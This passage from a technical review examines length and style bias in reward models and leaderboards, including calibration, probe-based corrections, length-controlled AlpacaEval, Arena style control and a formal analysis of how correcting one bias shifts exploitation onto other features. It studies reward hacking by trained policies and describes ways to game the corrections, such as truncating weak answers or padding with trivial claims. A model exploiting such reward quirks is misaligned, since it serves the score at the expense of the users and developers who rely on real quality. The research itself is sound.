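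Calibration still worked well on RewardBench, a standard test made up of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Across 33 reward models, it cut the average size of the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character only reduced the correlation to 0.21. The best variant, which applied the penalty first and then the curve, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average and at worst lowered it by about one point.

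The fixed penalty also failed to improve one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, and made another worse at judging language models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to reward models scoring on different scales.

They also used the calibrated rewards for training. Two language models each wrote five answers to about 60,000 prompts. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt were then paired for DPO. The table shows two of the four combinations of language model and reward model. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, with a statistical correction for length.

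| | Llama-3-8B: win rate | Characters | Gemma-2-9B: win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Raw reward | 41.0% | 2,438 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Length penalty | 48.4% | 1,996 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Calibrated reward | 50.5% | 1,858 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

With Llama, calibration gave the shortest answers and the highest win rate. With Gemma, the calibrated policy wrote longer answers than the penalized one but still had a higher win rate, so brevity alone does not explain the benefit. Both corrections also reduced how much DPO lowered the models' average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

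The same procedure works for any feature that a developer can count, but the developer has to identify the feature first. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of headers, lists and bold strings, accuracy on RewardBench rose by nearly two points. Fein and colleagues later found that calibration works less well when a system chooses among many answers to one prompt.

### Nonlinear, counterfactual and prompt-specific corrections

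A method that measures only linear correlation can miss an obvious length preference. Suppose a reward model gives answers of 100 words a reward of 0, 200 words a reward of 1, and 300 words a reward of 0. The linear correlation is zero, yet a policy trained on this reward would learn to write 200 words whatever the question.

Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM for such cases. They first train an ordinary reward model and leave its bias in place. A small second network then sees nothing but the length of each answer and learns to produce a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage the reward model minimizes

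|ρ(r, r̂)| − log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ),

averaged over the data, so it has to predict people's choices while becoming uncorrelated with r̂. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps. If the reward model develops a new dependence on length, the small network can learn it at its next turn. In tests with best-of-N and DPO, the method reduced verbosity and raised length-corrected win rates.

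This removes a more flexible shape of bias than ODIN does, but it can also remove reward that longer answers deserve.

Developers can use counterfactual pairs without modelling the bias. The developer changes one feature of an answer, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and trains the reward model on both versions. Pairs like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues built for testing could be used this way. RRM, a related method that Zhao and colleagues describe, uses a causal framework to generate extra training pairs and balance the data. If the shorter version wins in every added pair, a reward model can learn to favour brevity for its own sake. Labelling some pairs as ties, or adding pairs in which the longer version contains useful detail and wins, would reduce that risk.

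Prompt-specific corrections deal with the fact that some questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues' method, ALBM, uses a prompt analyzer to adjust the reward according to the question. In terms of ODIN's two heads, a control of this type could take the form

r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y),

with a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 is ODIN, and a weight of 1 restores the whole reward. A request for the boiling point of water should have a weight near 0, and a request for a beginner's stretching routine a higher one. This could preserve the deserved part of the length reward, but only if the analyzer judges correctly how much detail the user wants. Where it assigns too high a weight, padding pays again.

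### Reward models that penalize verbosity

Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where they could lengthen a solution without changing its final answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and they picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words.

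A reward model that measures correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one as often in the long version as in the short version. The first two columns of figures show how often each model did so. The last column shows the results of the verbose test after the team's proposed correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose, after correction |
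|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the classic bias toward length. It did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The other four models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. They ranked a shorter incorrect solution above it in 29% to 44% of pairs, compared with an error rate of 15% to 25% when the correct solution was concise.

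Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same models with and without the curation. The rewriting may also have made some solutions confusing or introduced errors, which would justify a lower reward. A mild preference for brevity between two correct solutions is reasonable, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness, as it did here in a substantial minority of pairs.

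### Removing the length direction

The team's correction acts inside the reward model, just before it computes the score. At that point the model represents each answer as a vector h. The team averaged these vectors over verbose correct solutions and again over concise correct ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p, which they call a probe. They then removed from every vector the part that lies along p:

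h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the reward is a linear function of the vector, with weights w, this changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Here p · h measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose, and w · p measures how much verbosity raises or lowers the score. The correction removes a bonus when w · p is positive and a penalty when it is negative. The developer does not need to know in advance the bias's direction or how it varies with word count.

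For DeBERTa, the advantage of verbose solutions disappeared, and the model did slightly worse than chance on both versions. Its apparent skill on the verbose test had come from length. AllenAI's model recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, and two of the Skywork models recovered most of their losses. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point in all four newer models.

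The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI's model lost about two points. The direction also captures whatever else the rewriting changed, such as extra explanation of each step, so the correction may remove some useful information along with the reaction to length.

In most of the models, length seems to lie mainly along one direction. In AllenAI's model, a simple classifier could separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance after one direction was removed. In the smallest Skywork model, much of the separation remained, so removing one direction is probably not enough there.

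The RewardBench2 results also show why the correlation between length and reward is a poor guide to correcting a reward model. All four newer models gave higher rewards to longer answers there, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, although they penalized verbosity in the math test. Longer answers in a mixed dataset may often be better, and a reward model can score them higher for that reason while still penalizing extra words when correctness is fixed. The probe lowered DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised that of AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. Calibrating AllenAI's model to zero correlation would instead reduce its rewards for long answers further, including the correct ones.

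## Correcting leaderboards for length and style

Length bias also affects comparisons between finished models. A leaderboard ranks models by how often human or language-model judges prefer their answers, so a model can rank higher by writing longer ones. The corrections resemble those for reward models, but they change only the scores, not the models.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed the baseline model's win rate by changing a single line in its prompt. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against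 its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

Here m is the tested model and b the baseline. The difference θ_m − θ_b measures their relative strength. Δ is how much longer m's answer is than b's, s is the standard deviation of Δ, and φ is the effect of length, which the team estimates separately for each model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

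The corrected win rate drops the length term and averages the rest over all instructions:

LC win rate = 100 · average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

As an invented example, suppose a model is 0.4 weaker than the baseline, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. Ignoring the instruction term, length adds tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), about 59%. At equal length, the predicted chance would be σ(−0.4), about 40%.

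The correction made the benchmark harder to game. The baseline model's win rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. Across all models tested, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from 25% of the win rate to 10%, partly because win rates were higher after correction. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since concise answers can leave out useful information.

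Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, also improved. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real difference was moderate (p = 0.07). Proprietary models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while a Mistral-based model from Snorkel that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling fell eight.

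Someone can also exploit the correction itself by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its good answers at about the baseline's length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2% and barely affected unmanipulated entries.

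### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a score for each model.

In mid-2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high there. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks, but also to a competitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing slightly too many requests. The group that ran the site then tested the effect of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. The model becomes

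P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z ),

where the β's are the models' scores, z holds the style differences and γ their coefficients. Each style difference is a normalized version of (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f is the token count or the number of headers, lists or bold elements. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each coefficient in γ is the same for all models.

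| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect on votes. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in normalized length gives the longer answer about 56% of the votes, while the same advantage in lists gives the answer with more lists less than 51%.

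The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, even though the votes are the same. This is probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length. A large formatting effect in an analysis that ignores length is therefore weak evidence that voters care about formatting itself.

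The table shows how the corrections changed the overall ranks of five models.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Claude 3 Opus went from 14th to 7th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

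These adjustments use observational data. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which can make the answer both longer and more accurate. Style control may overcorrect in such cases.

### Tone, emoji and later corrections

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but that figure is not adjusted for length or formatting. In the full regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, so emoji brought no measurable advantage of their own. With all these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick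 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose.

The post opens with the observation that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Migration could explain this, but so could other changes in how developers train models. The coefficients show no sign that voters' preferences moved from length to formatting. Eight months after the first analysis, the formatting coefficients were still 0.029 or less, and the length coefficient had hardly changed. However, these coefficients measure how voters respond to style, not how often models use it.

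Style control is now the default view of the text leaderboard, according to an October 2026 entry in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but its public dataset has no separate ranking for tone or emoji. In August 2025, the search leaderboard went back to ranking models without style control by default because style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

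Some later corrections address biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, it found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. It added a feature for each effect to the regression.

### Selection by developers

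A length control in the reward changes the updates a policy receives during training, whereas a corrected leaderboard scores finished answers without updating the model's parameters. The leaderboard score can influence later models only through people, who decide which version to release, which training method to keep and which result to advertise.

Selection can still favour a new proxy feature. Suppose a developer has three candidate models and releases whichever scores highest. The numbers are invented.

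| Candidate | Quality | Bonus for length | Bonus for tone | Raw score | Score after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cheerful | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Plain | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Correcting the leaderboard for length leads the developer to release the cheerful model instead of the wordy one. This makes cheerfulness more common among released models, although no model has changed. The cheerful model is still better than the wordy one, so the bias has migrated but the correction keeps some of its benefit, whereas bias substitution implies losing all of it. Correcting for tone as well would put the plain model first.

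Choosing between models by leaderboard score works like best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers. It usually puts less optimization pressure on the score than training does, because each candidate is expensive to build and developers have other evidence about quality. The pressure grows if developers use the results to change their preference data or reward model, because the next round of training then optimizes against the changed version.

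There are signs that developers respond to leaderboards. The models that lost most from AlpacaEval's length correction were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's length bias, but the same pattern could arise without developers intending it, because reward models also favour length. LMArena has promoted pre-release testing as a way to "help models optimize for millions of real people's preferences."

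This kind of selection has also become easier. Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval generates votes with a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes, and it can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. On models released after April 2026, its ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at above 0.98. That result may not carry over to a model that a developer picked from many candidates for its top AutoEval score, since picking this way also favours candidates that the reward model overrates.

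### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, in *The Llama 4 herd*. As Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out, the announcement promoted one of them, Maverick, by citing an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess.) The Maverick model released for download was a different version, and testers soon noticed that it behaved differently.

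LMArena said in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena released more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version and updated its policies. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants and that this one was a chat-optimized version, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The same article notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd, according to The Decoder.

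Meta's case is strong evidence that selection by developers matters. Meta had at least two versions of a model and used the score of one, optimized for human preference, to promote the other. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. That deals with stale scores but does not stop a developer from testing several variants and releasing the most popular one.

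Meta's variant is much weaker evidence for migration. The Decoder suggested that Meta may have optimized it for human evaluators through detailed, well-structured answers. Style control had covered length and formatting since the previous August, so on this account the variant relied on familiar exploits. In LMArena's analysis of tone, the variant fell after a correction for style, tone and emoji together, which doesn't show which feature was responsible. Neither company's statement explains how Meta built the variant or whether any length correction affected Meta's choice of it. Evidence of migration would require the scores of Meta's other candidates, with and without the correction, and a sign that the correction changed which one Meta submitted.

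### Style as part of what users want

One objection to all these corrections is that style is part of a good answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a warm tone may help someone who is worried about a medical result. Arena accepts this and writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." If voters like headers because headers help them find what they need, style control stops counting a real strength. AlpacaEval's correction has the same problem, because it compares models as if their answers had equal length, even when one model is better at judging how long an answer should be.

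The objection is right that a regression on votes cannot separate useful style from decoration. But people often vote without checking the facts, and good presentation can hide mistakes. Automatic judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. An uncorrected ranking is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a pleasant assistant, but a poor basis for claiming that one model knows more than another.

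Arena now also measures errors directly. In July 2026, it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. For a sample of comparisons, the system extracts each claim that someone could check on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, by a margin that depends on the gap. The final scores minimize

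(1 − w) · (loss on human votes) + w · (loss on factual comparisons),

plus a small regularization term, with w set at 0.25. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) presents this as a more direct answer to the worry behind style control, which is that good presentation may win votes for false information.

Across roughly 130,000 text comparisons, about 87% of the claims were true. Human preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Votes alone are therefore a poor measure of factual accuracy, but this does not prove that style misled the voters, who may have valued other qualities.

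The new measure can also be exploited. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model can protect its factual score by saying little. Arena relies on human votes to penalize such answers. Padding can also raise the score, because it is an average over claims. An answer whose only claim has a 50% chance of being true scores 0.5, but adding four obvious facts raises that to about 0.9. Human votes are a weaker safeguard against padding, since voters tend to prefer longer answers.

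## What it means for an exploit to move to another feature

To find out whether a length penalty caused a model to use more lists, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues base their definition of bias substitution on this comparison.

### Comparing two optimized policies

The developer starts from one reference policy and optimizes it twice at the same β, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. The comparison gives a change in true quality,

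ΔJ = average true reward with the control − average true reward without it,

and a drift for each spurious feature j that the control does not target,

Δ_j = average of feature j with the control − average of feature j without it.

Each policy's averages are over its own answers. Together, ΔJ and the drifts determine the outcome.

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
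|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with redirection |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Neither formula includes the reference policy's style. Suppose the reference policy writes one list per answer, and optimizing the original reward raises this to four. If optimizing the corrected reward also leads to four, the drift is zero even though training made lists more common, because the length control did not cause the increase. If optimizing the corrected reward leads to six, the control is responsible for two of them.

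A length control that halves the length of answers without changing their quality has worked as intended, but it will be classified as having "no effect" unless shorter answers score higher on the measure of true quality.

The table also does not distinguish between directions of drift, so a length control counts as redirection whether it makes lists rarer or more common. An exploit has moved only if the other feature shifts further in the direction that the reward favours.

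Features that harm quality are harder to classify. Suppose a confident tone leads readers to accept errors, so that true reward falls as confidence rises. Because confidence then affects true reward, the strict definition no longer counts it as spurious. If a length control made answers more confident and less useful, this would be overcorrection under a literal reading of the table, although most people would say that the exploit had moved. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious if a developer sets out to correct it, which mostly avoids the problem.

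### Why removing one reward moves other features

Lamparth and colleagues apply the definition to a case simple enough to solve by hand. Three features describe each answer: its length, a second spurious feature and its quality. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. Under that policy, the features follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, so Σ(1,j) is the correlation between length and feature j. The reward is c · φ, the sum of the features φ weighted by c.

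The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by exp(c · φ / β). The reference density is proportional to exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), and completing the square gives

−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + c · φ / β = −½ (φ − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − Σc/β) + constant.

This is again a normal distribution with covariance Σ, but its mean is now Σc/β. Optimization moves the whole distribution of answers by Σc/β and leaves its shape unchanged. If the reward gives length a weight of a and the control deletes that weight, the average of feature j changes by

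Δ_j = −a · Σ(1,j) / β.

Suppose a = 3, the second feature has a weight of 1, β = 1, and quality is uncorrelated with both length and the second feature. If length and the second feature have a correlation of −0.4, the control raises the second feature's average from 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 to 1. If the correlation is +0.4, the control lowers the average from 2.2 to 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the average stays at 1.

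The formula for the change does not include the second feature's own weight, so the feature would move by the same 1.2 even if that weight were zero. It moves because the reward for length had been pushing it up or down as a side effect, and the control ends that side effect. In all three cases the feature ends at 1, where it would have been if the reward model had never rewarded length. So at a fixed β, the feature rises at −0.4 because the length reward is no longer holding it down, not because of a search for a new exploit. The control still causes the rise, and users who dislike the feature will see more of it.

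Average length can also stay above or below the reference policy's after the control. At a correlation of +0.4, the reward for the second feature keeps average length 0.4 above the reference policy's, even though length itself is no longer rewarded. A developer who sees that answers are still somewhat long may conclude that the control was too weak and strengthen it, which would penalize length itself.

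The formula confirms the earlier prediction that if longer answers contain more lists and hedges, a length control at a fixed β makes lists rarer and an unhedged tone more common.

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between length and another feature is the one among those answers. Across a whole dataset, length and lists may be positively correlated because questions about software installation get long answers with many lists, while translation requests get short answers with none. But among the possible answers to one installation question, the longer ones might contain fewer lists because they explain the steps in full paragraphs. In that case, a length control would make lists more common in answers to that question.

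The same formula gives the change in true quality. If the true reward is w times the quality feature, then

ΔJ = −a · w · Σ(1,3) / β.

With a = 3 and w = β = 1, true quality falls by 0.6 if the correlation between length and quality is +0.2, and rises by 0.6 if it is −0.2. The correlation between length and the second feature does not affect this result. In this model, harmful substitution and overcorrection both lose quality because longer answers were better and the control made answers shorter. The change in the second feature accompanies the loss but does not cause it. A fall in quality alongside a rise in confidence is therefore not enough to show that confidence caused the loss.

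### Keeping β fixed or keeping the KL fixed

Lamparth and colleagues describe a control as moving optimization pressure onto "correlated proxies". The image suggests that the total amount of optimization stays the same and has to go somewhere. At a fixed β, it does not stay the same. In the linear case, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = cᵀΣc / (2β²).

With uncorrelated features, weights of 3 on length, 1 on the second feature and 1 on quality, and β = 1, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 11/2 = 5.5. Deleting the weight on length reduces it to 1 without changing the second feature or quality.

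A developer can instead limit how far the policy may move. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes both versions of the problem. In the constrained version, the policy maximizes reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence. The solution has the same exponential form as before, but β is replaced by a number set so that the policy reaches the limit. If a control removes a large part of the reward, this number falls, which strengthens the effect of each part that remains.

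An invented example shows the difference, though it goes beyond the fixed-β analysis of Lamparth and colleagues. It uses the same weights of (3, 1, 1), uncorrelated features and a KL budget of 5.5. Before the control, the averages shift by (3, 1, 1). After it, only the second feature and quality are rewarded, and the policy reaches the budget when the number that replaces β has fallen from 1 to about 0.43. The averages then shift by (0, 2.35, 2.35). The control has more than doubled both the second exploit and the gain in true quality. This case is classed as success with redirection in the table of outcomes.

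The two effects can also combine. The next table shows the same calculation for different correlations between length and the second feature. Quality is still uncorrelated with both.

| Correlation | Second feature before the control | After, same β | After, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.07 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.35 |
| +0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.59 |
| +0.6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.70 |

At a correlation of +0.4, the second feature falls if β stays fixed but rises if the KL stays fixed. It falls in both cases only when the correlation is above about +0.56. A prediction about lists therefore depends on how the developer runs the training as well as on how strongly lists correlate with length. Quality starts at 1 in every row. It stays at 1 if β is fixed, but rises to the same value as the second feature if the KL is fixed.

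For a given N, a length control changes which answer best-of-N picks but leaves the strength of selection much the same. Mroueh proves, under mild conditions, that the formula Gao and colleagues use for the KL divergence of best-of-N is an upper bound for any reward, and is exact if no two answers can tie.

PPO trained to its optimum with a constant β is the fixed-β case, but many training runs also rescale their rewards. In the linear model, cᵀΣc is the variance of the reward, so dividing rewards by their standard deviation gives the same KL before and after the control. GRPO similarly divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A run that stops long before the optimum fits neither case exactly, so a developer would have to measure its KL.

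Lamparth and colleagues discuss this change of scale and propose a version of the control that rescales the corrected reward to match the original's overall size. In the uncorrelated example, the result of their plain control is "no effect" because neither the second feature nor quality changes. The rescaled control removes the same feature from the same reward, but its result is success with redirection.

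A control can also increase the variance of the reward. In one example, the reward gives length a weight of 0.5 and gives quality and a second feature weights of 1 each. Length has a correlation of −0.4 with quality and −0.6 with the second feature, so the length term partly cancels the other two. Removing it raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2, so at the same β the corrected policy ends up further from the reference policy than the uncorrected one.

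### What makes a feature cheap

The reward gained per unit of KL measures how cheap a feature is. Suppose feature j has weight c_j, has a standard deviation of s_j under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the others. Raising its average by d earns c_j · d in reward and costs d² / (2s_j²) in KL. If a policy spends K units of KL on this feature alone, it gains

c_j · s_j · √(2K).

For any given K, the easiest feature to exploit is the one with the largest c_j · s_j (or its absolute value, if the reward penalizes the feature). So a feature can be easy to exploit because the reward depends strongly on it, or because the reference policy's answers already vary widely on it.

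More generally, Mroueh proves that if the rewards of the reference policy's answers have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than √(2σ² · KL) in average reward, where σ measures the spread of those rewards. A single normally distributed feature reaches this limit exactly.

The square root means diminishing returns, because doubling the reward gained takes four times the KL. As a result, the optimal policy shifts every rewarded feature at once, rather than exhausting one before moving to another, and divides the KL between them in proportion to (c_j · s_j)². With weights of (3, 1, 1) and equal spreads, length takes 9/11 of the KL and the other two features take 1/11 each. At the optimum, a little more KL would add the same reward on any of the three. The "next" feature can mean the one that grows most after a control, but in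 the linear case that feature had already shifted before the control.

Quality may be hard to improve through training. A model that rarely knows the answer to a hard question writes few correct answers for training to favour, but it can easily vary its formatting. In the fixed-KL example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1. When the control removes the reward for length, the second feature then rises from 1 to about 3.04, while quality rises only from 0.09 to 0.27. If each unit of the second feature also lowered overall quality for readers by 0.2 units, the control would lower overall quality by about 0.22. A length control can therefore do harm even when length itself has no value and the reward model gives accuracy full credit.

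Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which effort is the limited resource. They adapt an economic model in which a worker neglects tasks that the employer does not measure. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. At the optimum, an extra unit of effort brings the same weighted return on every dimension that receives any. They note that formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. In such a model, reducing the reward for length frees effort for all the other dimensions, including accuracy.

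It is less clear that a language model has a fixed stock of effort to divide. Turning a correct paragraph into bullet points takes a few tokens but doesn't make it less correct. The KL budget is easier to justify because developers set it or can measure it. Wang and Huang also observe that fixes tend to lead to new gaming on dimensions nobody was monitoring. But their theorem predicts that dimensions the evaluation misses receive too little effort. In their model, too much effort goes to dimensions the evaluation covers and overweights.

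### Rewards that omit something people value

The rewards discussed so far include quality along with features that deserve no credit. A reward can also omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a model where people care about L attributes of the world, but the reward covers fewer than L. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can improve only if another gets worse.

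Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher, so the state would not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. A further theorem gives conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below any given level of utility, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if each attribute has diminishing benefits and costs that do not vanish.

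In their example, the designers of a content recommender care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the reward. Overall utility rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens when the reward contains any other pair of these attributes.

The theorem suggests a way for length controls to fail. If users value thoroughness and the reward model rewards it only through length, removing the reward for length makes thoroughness an omitted attribute. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimization would then push thoroughness to its minimum. The effect is milder in the linear case, where an unrewarded feature stays at the reference policy's level unless it is correlated with something that is still rewarded. The KL penalty accounts for much of the difference, because it penalizes departures from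 the reference policy even in features that don't affect the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy in which the system keeps every attribute omitted from the reward at its starting value. Any gain in a suitable reward is then a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard to do when nobody can list the omitted attributes. A KL penalty needs no such list, but it discourages useful and harmful changes alike.

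Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each step, the designer rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and replaces the reward before the system has moved far. Each step then increases utility, as long as the system does not waste resources. If it might waste them, switching the system off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

This result partly supports correcting one bias after another. It does not guarantee that every patch helps, because the designer in the model sees the true state of the world and knows what matters most at that point. Lamparth and colleagues worry about developers who lack this information. If a developer approves a length control without checking what else it changed, the next correction may start from a bias that the control created.

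### Why a fixed set of answers cannot identify the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of answers such as those in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set is always enough to distinguish success, success with redirection, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

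The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the audit answers, the rewards and the control the same. The original reward is the sum of length, a second spurious feature and quality, and the control removes length. The four reference policies differ in how length relates to the other two features. The table gives the results for β = 1. The third row uses a correlation of 0.1, but in the paper it can be any small positive value.

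| Correlation of length with the second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with redirection |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four rows because its inputs are the same. The outcomes differ because optimization reweights the reference policy's answers, so the result depends on how length, quality and the second feature vary together in those answers, which the audit set doesn't show.

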